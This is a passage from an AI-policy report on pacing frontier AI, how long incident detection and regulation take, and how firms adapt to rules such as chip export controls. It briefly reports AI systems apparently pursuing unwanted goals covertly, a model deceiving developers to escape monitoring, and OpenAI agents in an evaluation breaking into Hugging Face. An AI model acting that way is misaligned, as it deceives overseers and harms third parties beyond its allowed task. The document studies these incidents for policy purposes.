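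By November, people at the AI Futures Project were recommending a cap on the share of compute used for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to disclose how they use their compute, having auditors verify the figures, and limiting capability research to 15 per cent of the total. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

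In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, so supporters can promise benefits that might never appear. The proposals above are specific enough to criticise, but no government has tried any of them.

A national limit also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, with about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The AI Futures Project adds that the American models available for Chinese companies to copy or steal would be less advanced. Lifland doubts that a national limit could make the risk very small, because that would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

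### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. For instance, an established company might support rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. These positions partly answer the concern that a company might support the law as a shield, since a company with that aim would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

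This addresses the suspicion that Anthropic wants weak rules, but not the suspicion that it wants expensive ones. Whether the costs would favour established companies depends on how the rules are designed. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier hurts the leaders most, because their rivals can use the time to catch up, but audits and risk assessments may take a larger share of a small developer's income.

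Rules that depend on an official's judgement are also easier for anyone with influence to exploit. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. The objection is therefore more serious for the discretionary parts of Amodei's plan than for a fixed wait.

Some critics also doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the company's earlier proposal for a pause was not "a genuine call to slow down". A rule could still work even if its supporters had selfish motives, as long as it bound them too.

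### Testing rules on simulated firms

Paz, who also wrote *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, wants governments to look for likely adaptations to a rule before they adopt it. Officials in a policy simulation laboratory would use an agent-based model, which simulates many actors with their own ways of making decisions. Simulated large companies, start-ups, universities and open-source groups would respond to a draft law. If the firms divided their systems to avoid the law, for example, officials could try a version that audited the whole decision process instead of each part.

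So far, Paz has demonstrated the method only on student dropout in the engineering programmes at Tucumán. In that simulation, higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules had modest effects by themselves, but much larger ones when the university also shortened its chains of prerequisite courses. Some combinations of reforms kept struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout, a side effect that a simpler analysis would miss.

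They do not show that it can predict how people will respond to a new rule. The student model reproduces patterns in past data, but Paz reports no case where the university adopted a simulated reform and got the expected result. Nobody has built the AI version, and the company that divides its system is an invented example. Paz acknowledges that comparable data on AI firms do not yet exist, and that those firms have far more power to influence their regulators than students do.

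Running a simulation also takes time. If it added three months to the three-year delay in the earlier example, the product would cause about 7,750 incidents before the rule took effect, up from 5,450. A government could avoid most of that added delay by building and testing the model before it had a rule to try out.

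## How long detection and regulation have taken in practice

The three-year delay in the earlier examples was an assumption. In actual cases, the time from an incident or a first proposal to an official measure has ranged from six days to more than seven years. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether an authority already had the power to act when the problem arose. The first part of the delay, before anyone outside a company knows of a harm, is harder to measure because most of the data come from news stories.

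### From harm to record

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between incident and report across 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The incidents occurred between July 2014 and February 2025 and came from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based largely on news reports. The study borrowed methods that epidemiologists use when reports of a disease arrive late and incomplete.

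A minority of very late reports account for most of that figure. The researchers fitted the delays to a log-normal curve, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The fitted curve has a median of about 17 days, with roughly one delay in eight longer than a year. The researchers excluded delays of more than five years, so the true mean may be higher.

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the median reporting delay after 2021 was one day, but quick reports of single incidents did not make the trend obvious. The raw count of incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. When Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they found that the risk had shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count showed it.

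*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016. The median delay between the start of the harm and the date of the database entry was 117 days, among incidents where both dates were known. The middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days.

| Incidents | Statistic | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Mean | 170 days |
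| Autonomous vehicles | Median of the fitted curve | About 17 days |
| Deepfakes after 2021 | Median | 1 day |
| AI incidents of all kinds | Median | 117 days |

The 117-day figure covers fewer than half of the incidents, because only 4,276 had a known start date. If a record gave just the month or year, Allmendinger and colleagues used the first day of that period. A harm recorded only as starting in 2024 would count as starting on 1 January, which could add almost a year to the measured delay. The delay also depends on the type of harm, since a crash happens at one moment but biased hiring software can reject people for months before anybody notices a pattern.

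### What news-based databases miss

These statistics cover delays only for incidents that someone has reported, so they leave out harms that are never reported and recent harms that have not been reported yet.

Growth makes this second problem worse. Suppose that half of all incidents become known at once and half after a year, so the true average delay is six months. If incidents double every six months, there are four times as many this year as last year. The late reports arriving now are of last year's incidents, so they make up only 20 per cent of new entries, and the average delay in the database is 2.4 months. The one-day figure for deepfakes could be too short for this reason.

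Journalists also choose what to cover. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that news coverage favours incidents that are novel or emotive, or that cause measurable harm such as a death. They searched AI conversations that users had shared on the social network X. In posts from October 2025 to March 2026, they found 698 incidents in which an AI system appeared to pursue unwanted goals covertly, or did something closely related. Such a search could detect an incident within minutes, but only if a user notices it and posts it.

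Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, which provides a rare check on the news-based AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents a month. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two monthly series. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a statistically significant correlation, so late reporting alone can't explain the difference.

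Measures based on the DMV's records and on the news database can move in opposite directions. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV's records fell almost to zero, but the news-based measure rose because the suspension attracted coverage.

Company disclosures fill few of the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The measured delays are therefore too short in some ways and too long in others, and nobody knows which error is larger.

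### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents to an authority. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the EU's deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
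|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk |
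| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| California, autonomous vehicle testing | 10 days | When the collision happens |

Only the vehicle rule counts its reporting deadline from the event. Under the others, a company that takes six months to notice a problem can still report it on time. Noticing often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

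The legal definitions of an incident also exclude some warning signs. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. California's definition, which New York has adopted, covers some dangerous behaviour before harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But it counts losing control of a model as an incident only if this causes death or bodily injury.

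An EU authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report. With the 15-day reporting deadline, an official response should come at most 22 days after a company becomes aware of an incident, or 17 days if someone died. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think even a deadline of 2 to 15 days is too long for an emergency in which officials need information within hours or minutes.

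Companies and authorities have little experience with the EU deadlines so far. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The reporting duty for high-risk systems will probably have no practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules that define those systems begin to apply.

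### From an event to an official response

The table compares several recent cases. The delay shown for the EU's high-risk rules starts at the Commission's proposal because the rules did not respond to any one incident, so the full delay from the first harm is longer.

| Case | Start | Response | Time taken | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | Rules apply, 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | New law |
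| EU rules for high-risk AI in other products | Proposal, April 2021 | Rules apply, 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | New law |
| EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | Grok scandal, around the start of 2026 | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | About 11 months | Amendment to an existing law |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Break-in, July 2026 | California sues, 16 November 2026 | About 4 months | Existing right to sue |
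| Waymo on California freeways | Cars enter a closed construction zone, 5 November 2026 | DMV bars freeway driving, 11 November 2026 | 6 days | Existing permits |

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after it was proposed. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply two years later, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices three years later. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, the EU postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12.

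Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress real women and children in photographs, and posted the results on X. The European Union's amending regulation bans AI systems built for this purpose. It also bans general image tools if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation does not name Grok, but it refers to the widespread use of systems that make such images and an urgent need to prohibit them.

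Legislators could move quickly because a suitable bill was already under way, whereas a separate law would have had to start from the beginning. The European Commission had published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, before the scandal. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June.

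The 11-month figure also depends on counting from the scandal, though apps for undressing photographs existed long before Grok. The ban took four years and nine months if counted from March 2022, the date Abraham and colleagues give for the start of the lasting rise in deepfake risk. Their data include fraud and other uses of deepfakes, so that date is only a rough guide for this harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an investigation in August. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state could sue without a new AI law, but a court may take years to decide the case, and OpenAI has no new duty until the court issues an order or the parties settle.

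Three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. The agency cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

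The recurring problem was at least six months old when the DMV imposed its restriction. Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones, SFist (2026) reported at the time. By then, 13 incidents had occurred in closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company recalled about 4,000 vehicles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Service began to return on 29 July, first in Phoenix. The DMV's restriction came almost six months after the May pause.

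### Whether delay is inherent in regulation

The quickest responses in the table used powers that already existed. The California DMV's rules allow driverless cars on public roads only as permitted under the state's vehicle code, so the agency could change the conditions of a permit without asking the legislature. The AI Act follows a similar plan. Its high-risk rules will have taken more than six years to create, but once they apply, an authority should be able to respond to an incident within about three weeks.

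Passing a permit law still takes time, but California passed its law in 2012, long before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so most of the delay came before this harm began. A legislature that sets up a permit system in advance needs to know what kind of product will require a permit, but it doesn't have to predict the particular fault.

The power to act does not by itself ensure a fast response. The DMV had the same authority over Waymo's permits in May as in November. It may have had good reason to let the company try a repair first, since Waymo had already taken its cars off the freeways. But the repair failed, and the six-day response time counts only from the last in a series of incidents.

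The measures also differ greatly in scope. The EU's high-risk rules cover employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure in 27 countries, whereas the DMV restricted one company on one type of road. A new law that narrow might have passed quickly too. The EU proposed, agreed on and brought into force its amendments to the AI Act in only about eight months, partly because the original high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the amendments' entry into force as 27 July, six days before that deadline. Passing a law can therefore take months or years, depending on its breadth and urgency.

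An authority also needs someone to give orders to. Abraham and colleagues contrast robotaxis, which a few companies run under government permits, with deepfake tools, which people copied thousands of times before any authority was ready. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended testing within nine days. No company could withdraw a deepfake program that anonymous users had already downloaded.

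Their before-and-after comparisons for deepfakes fit this explanation. Measured risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after broader measures such as the AI Act. The comparisons can't prove what caused either result, and the AI Act's main duties were not yet in force for most of the period. Still, they suggest that the EU's new image ban will work better against a company such as xAI than against someone running a downloaded tool at home.

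The cases support preparing powers in advance, but they don't show how much time this saves. They are also a biased sample, because each led to an official response. The table omits incidents that authorities had the power to deal with but ignored.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

As described earlier, the EU postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A technical standard turns a legal duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests and procedures that an engineer can follow. Guidance that firms could have used instead was also late.

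The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. The final law kept only the fixed dates, according to a law firm's guide to the changes (A&O Shearman, 2026), so the rules cannot start sooner if the support is ready early. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but under either version the rules could start with the standards still unfinished. The regulation directs the Commission to have the necessary support ready in time, but the Commission had also missed its earlier deadline for guidance on incident reports.

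Critics of the postponement, including digital-rights groups, reply that it leaves people exposed to systems that the EU has already classified as high-risk. They also object that firms that prepared for the original date gain nothing from doing so. Biased hiring software is no less harmful while a standard is missing, even though compliance is harder without one.

A clause on older systems strengthens the critics' case. If a firm has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The postponement also lets more systems stay outside the rules after 2027. If the number of high-risk models on the market doubled every year, a 16-month postponement would make the exempt group 2.5 times as large. The effect would be smaller if firms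 often made significant changes to their systems, because they would lose the exemption sooner.

Postponement might still be the better choice if the original rules would have produced only paperwork. Inspections can't begin until the responsible authorities exist, and firms that guess at a standard may have to redo the work. To judge the trade-off, a government would need to estimate how much harm the rules would have prevented in those 16 months, even without the standards. The EU's stated reasons concern the cost of compliance and legal certainty, and include no such estimate.

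### Delays measured in doublings

These delays can also be measured by how much AI training compute grows while a government prepares its response. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months. At that rate, it would double about 15 times between the proposal of the high-risk rules and their application in December 2027, growing about 40,000-fold. In the 11 months between the Grok scandal and the image ban, it would double about twice, a slightly more than fourfold increase.

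These figures are a poor measure of harm. A hiring program can discriminate without using much computing power, and software that digitally undresses people in photographs does not need a frontier language model. At Epoch AI's rate, training compute grew roughly 300-fold from March 2022 to September 2025. Over the same 43 months, Abraham and colleagues' adjusted measure of deepfake risk was nearly flat, though higher than before. The raw number of incidents rose as more people used the tools and news coverage increased.

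For autonomous vehicles, distance driven is a better guide to incidents than compute. Between December 2020 and November 2024, these vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall, but the trend was not statistically significant. A growing fleet can cause more incidents even as the rate per mile falls, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show whether regulation is falling behind.

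### The data that would settle the question

To measure the whole delay, researchers would need six dates for each incident: when the harm began, when the company noticed, when an authority learned of it, when the authority decided to act, when its measure took effect, and when the harm stopped. Most public records don't include even the first date. Researchers would also need to know what powers the authority held at the time and how widely people used the system.

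They would need to include near misses and incidents that led to no official action. Other dangerous industries routinely record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

Researchers could then compare similar incidents in places where the authority already had the power to intervene and places where it did not. Robotaxis would be a good subject because Waymo operates in 15 US cities and states have different rules for driverless cars. But a company's own response can hide the difference between authorities. After California's restriction, Waymo also limited its freeway driving in other markets, so a slower authority elsewhere had less reason to act.

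The EU's reporting duty could eventually supply many of the missing dates. But as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Researchers can measure the delays only if those authorities publish the dates, which they could do without naming the companies.

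## How AI firms have adapted to rules, and how much they offset

Even a rule made quickly can achieve little if firms undo its effect. The race models described earlier predict that AI laboratories would offset about a quarter of a safety rule's effect, and enough rules now exist to examine what firms have done. Public records document some adaptations, prosecutors and journalists allege others, and a few are hypothetical, described only in papers about what a firm could do.

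| Way of adapting | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Falling outside a definition | Training methods that a compute threshold may not count | Predicted |
| Redesigning a product | Nvidia's special chips for China | Observed |
| Breaking a rule in secret | Smuggling chips into China | Mostly alleged |
| Moving the activity | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Observed, and legal at the time |
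| Changing the rule | Lobbying against EU and US rules | Observed, but its effect is uncertain |
| Changing one's own promise | Anthropic's pledge to stop | Observed |
| Disclosing selectively | Warnings to investors about some kinds of harm | Observed, but the motive is inferred |

### Staying below a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing such a line:

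- **Fine-tuning:** the developer trains an existing model further on selected data. A US executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations left it unclear whether this counted.
- **Model reuse:** a new model learns from an existing one, which can cut the computation needed by a factor of about ten.
- **Model expansion:** the developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 per cent.
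- **More computation per answer:** using 100 to 1,000 times as much when the model runs can replace about 99 per cent of the training computation.

Training a model from scratch might take 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU threshold. A tenfold saving from reuse would cut that to 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators adjust for the saving, so that this model would still count as above the threshold. But their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and a fixed correction would also catch developers who had saved much less.

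They present all four as potential loopholes and do not claim that firms have used them to avoid the law. Proving that a firm had done so would be hard, because developers already use these techniques to save money. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above the EU threshold, so leading developers were not sacrificing capability to stay under it. They had little reason to, since the Act's duties for such models did not yet apply.

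The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no firm has used a loophole. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, without an independent way to check them. The United States revoked its order in January 2025. Cloud providers' billing records could supply a check now. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on a company trying to disguise its training.

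### Chips designed to fit the rule

US export controls on AI chips have produced far more evidence, because they have been in force since October 2022 and the government has revised them several times. The first version restricted chips according to their arithmetic performance and the speed of their network connections. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but had slower connections. The government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then developed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but unusually fast access to memory, so it was very good at running AI models but much less useful for training them.

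The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year, and in that time Chinese customers bought the computing power of about 155,000 Nvidia H100s. The H20 was sold until April 2025 and added the equivalent of another 224,000. Cigarette makers had exploited a similar weakness by putting ventilation holes where a smoking machine would leave them open. In both cases the rule relied on a measurement, and the manufacturer could change the measured result more than it changed what the measurement was supposed to represent.

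Nvidia broke no rule by doing this, and whether its new chips offset the rule depends on the rule's purpose. Selling a weaker chip was simply compliance if the government wanted to keep only the most powerful chips out of China, but it undid part of the rule's effect if the aim was to slow down Chinese AI.

The same is true of learning to use chips more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s efficiently to build its V3 and R1 models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article for the claim that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to economise. If so, the controls have backfired. However, a company with efficient methods and plenty of chips would do better still, so the controls could have made DeepSeek more efficient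 and still held it back.

Replacing American chips altogether has proved harder. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Even on that assumption, Huawei's chips would have supplied only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent by 2027.

### Smuggling

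Smuggling is clearly evasion, but much of the evidence for it has yet to be proved in court. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and investigative reports about chips that were missing or diverted to China by the end of 2025. The chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100). Two cases account for about 90% of the total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. A case that rests on a plea deal involved only 1,776 chips.

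Epoch AI thinks the real number of smuggled chips is almost certainly higher than alleged, though it could be lower if some allegations are false or some chips never reached China. It made two estimates, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sells. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter is, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

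Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons.

Violations take a long time to detect. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over shipments that allegedly began in October 2022. If the charges are right, the scheme ran for almost three years. Investigators had to reconstruct it from shipping and payment records because the controls govern a chip's sale and do not track where the chip goes afterwards.

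### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips abroad instead of smuggling them into China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. These arrangements were generally legal. Many Chinese customers had reserved computing power for five to seven years.

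The US government closed this route in stages. In May 2026 it issued guidance on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, whose position had been unclear for almost a year. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, data centres already running the chips did not have to stop. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, just over four years after the first controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says it wants to prevent companies from getting round them "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

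According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, so Tencent's Japanese deal would be about fifty times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

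The rule blocks some workarounds. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that operate as one, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its work among them. A supplier also needs a new licence if a data centre switches to Chinese customers after receiving its chips. A company might still stay below the limit by using separate, unlinked data centres, but no case is known, and the rule is only weeks old.

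Companies reacted within days. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. In a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent had announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028.

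These are expectations, and the most specific one comes from unnamed sources and depends on a complete loss of access. Chinese developers also face obstacles besides the November rule. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The next round of adaptation had already begun before the 90 days were up. Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times the size, and Alibaba is making more use of its own chips.

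### An estimate of the offset

Calculating how much adaptation has offset the export controls requires three figures for China's computing power: what it has now, what it would have under the controls if nobody had adapted, and what it would have without any controls. ChinaTalk has estimated the first, but considers its estimate reliable only to within a factor of ten.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
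|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

If nobody had adapted, China would have kept the chips it bought before October 2022, only about 63,000 of the total. If companies would have produced the Chinese-made chips anyway, it might also have had all of those, bringing the number to about 970,000.

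The hardest figure to find is how much AI computing power China would have had without the controls, because nobody has observed that situation. One clue is Nvidia's revenue before the rules of October 2023. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer as saying that China and the other affected countries had consistently brought in about 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI puts the world's stock of AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If China had obtained 20 per cent of that, it would have had 4 million.

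The direct effect of the controls is then a reduction from 4 million to 970,000, or about 3 million. The actual reduction is from 4 million to 2.8 million, or about 1.2 million, so the offset is 1 − (1.2 ÷ 3), or roughly 60 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, using unrounded figures.

| China's share of world computing power without controls | Offset if Chinese-made chips would exist anyway | Offset if they are all a response to the controls |
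|---|---|---|
| 15% | 92% | 95% |
| 20% | 62% | 71% |
| 25% | 47% | 56% |
| 30% | 37% | 47% |

The result therefore depends at least as much on a guess about what would have happened without export controls as on counting chips. The baseline could reasonably be lower or higher. Nvidia's figure includes countries other than China, and Google and Amazon have mostly kept their AI chips for their own data centres, so a fifth of Nvidia's sales would have been less than a fifth of all computing power. But AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that controls on chipmaking machines deprived China of a major industry. Without them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, which would raise the baseline and lower the offset.

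Uncertainty about the current total matters just as much. With a 20 per cent baseline and Chinese production held fixed, the offset ranges from 27 per cent at the low end of ChinaTalk's interval to 126 per cent at the high end. An offset above 100 per cent would mean that the controls had backfired. Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. If they are left out, perhaps because Chinese companies would have rented many of them anyway, the central estimate of the offset falls from 62 to 28 per cent.

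The controls have also changed. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 and began judging each application, subject to strict conditions. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government limited imports of the chip, so some of China's shortfall in computing power is due to its own choice rather than the US rule.

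### How evasion can be common while a rule still works

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. The same chips were only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent without smuggled chips, and that this share had been falling. Adding the smuggled chips brings China's share to about 8 per cent, well below both the 20 to 25 per cent in the baseline and the roughly 25 per cent that Google alone owned.

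Smuggled chips make up a large share of China's stock partly because the controls have kept the legal share small. If a rule cuts legal purchases from 100 chips to 10 and smugglers bring in 10 more, half of all chips are illegal, but the rule has still cut the total by 80. Smuggling is also much easier to notice than the sales a rule prevents, because each case can lead to an indictment and a news story. Prevented sales show up only in totals, such as China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which Fortune (2024) reported had dropped from as much as a quarter to a "mid-single-digit percentage" by early 2024.

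The controls can have a large effect on chips without having a large effect on AI. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. The offset therefore looked almost complete in test scores, but not in computing power. The chip shortage may instead have limited how many people could use the models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the shortage will start to affect the pace of new models too.

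### Changing the rule, or the promise

Companies can also try to change a rule before it affects them. When the EU agreed to postpone its high-risk rules, The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reported "a huge Big Tech lobbying effort", pressure from the Trump administration and complaints from businesses, especially in Germany. The deal also removed machinery from the AI Act because other rules already covered it.

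The lobbying is well documented, but there is little good evidence of its effect. The article gives no spending figures, and even precise ones would measure effort rather than influence. The missing technical standards could have led to a postponement without any lobbying. Business also did not get everything it wanted. According to the Greens in the European Parliament, negotiators blocked further exemptions for German industry, and the same deal added the ban on apps that undress people in photographs.

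The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Four months later, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's chief executive had already joined those of Intel and Qualcomm in urging the government to moderate an earlier round of controls, according to Shilov's article *Nvidia* on the technology site Tom's Hardware.

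If industry pressure did end the Diffusion Rule, it gave companies only a temporary exemption. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the old system, but it also introduced licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk of smuggling. An 18-month delay can still be worth a great deal to a company whose product is obsolete in two years.

A voluntary commitment is easier to change because the company doesn't need anyone's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop if it could not control its AI. In a headline, the AI Now Institute attributed the change to competition.

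That explanation fits both Gan's model, in which voluntary slowdown pledges collapse, and Anthropic's later support for a pause that would bind all developers. But a company that no longer wanted to pause might behave the same way. Anthropic changed its policy openly, so this was not evasion, but anyone who had relied on the promise as a safeguard lost that protection entirely. How much risk that adds depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which the promise could not guarantee.

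### What companies tell investors

Companies publicly traded in the United States must warn investors of risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face lawsuits for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues used these warnings to study which AI harms companies acknowledge. They sorted AI incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had warned of that type before the incident or did so in its next filing.

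For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had done neither. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and concentrated power.

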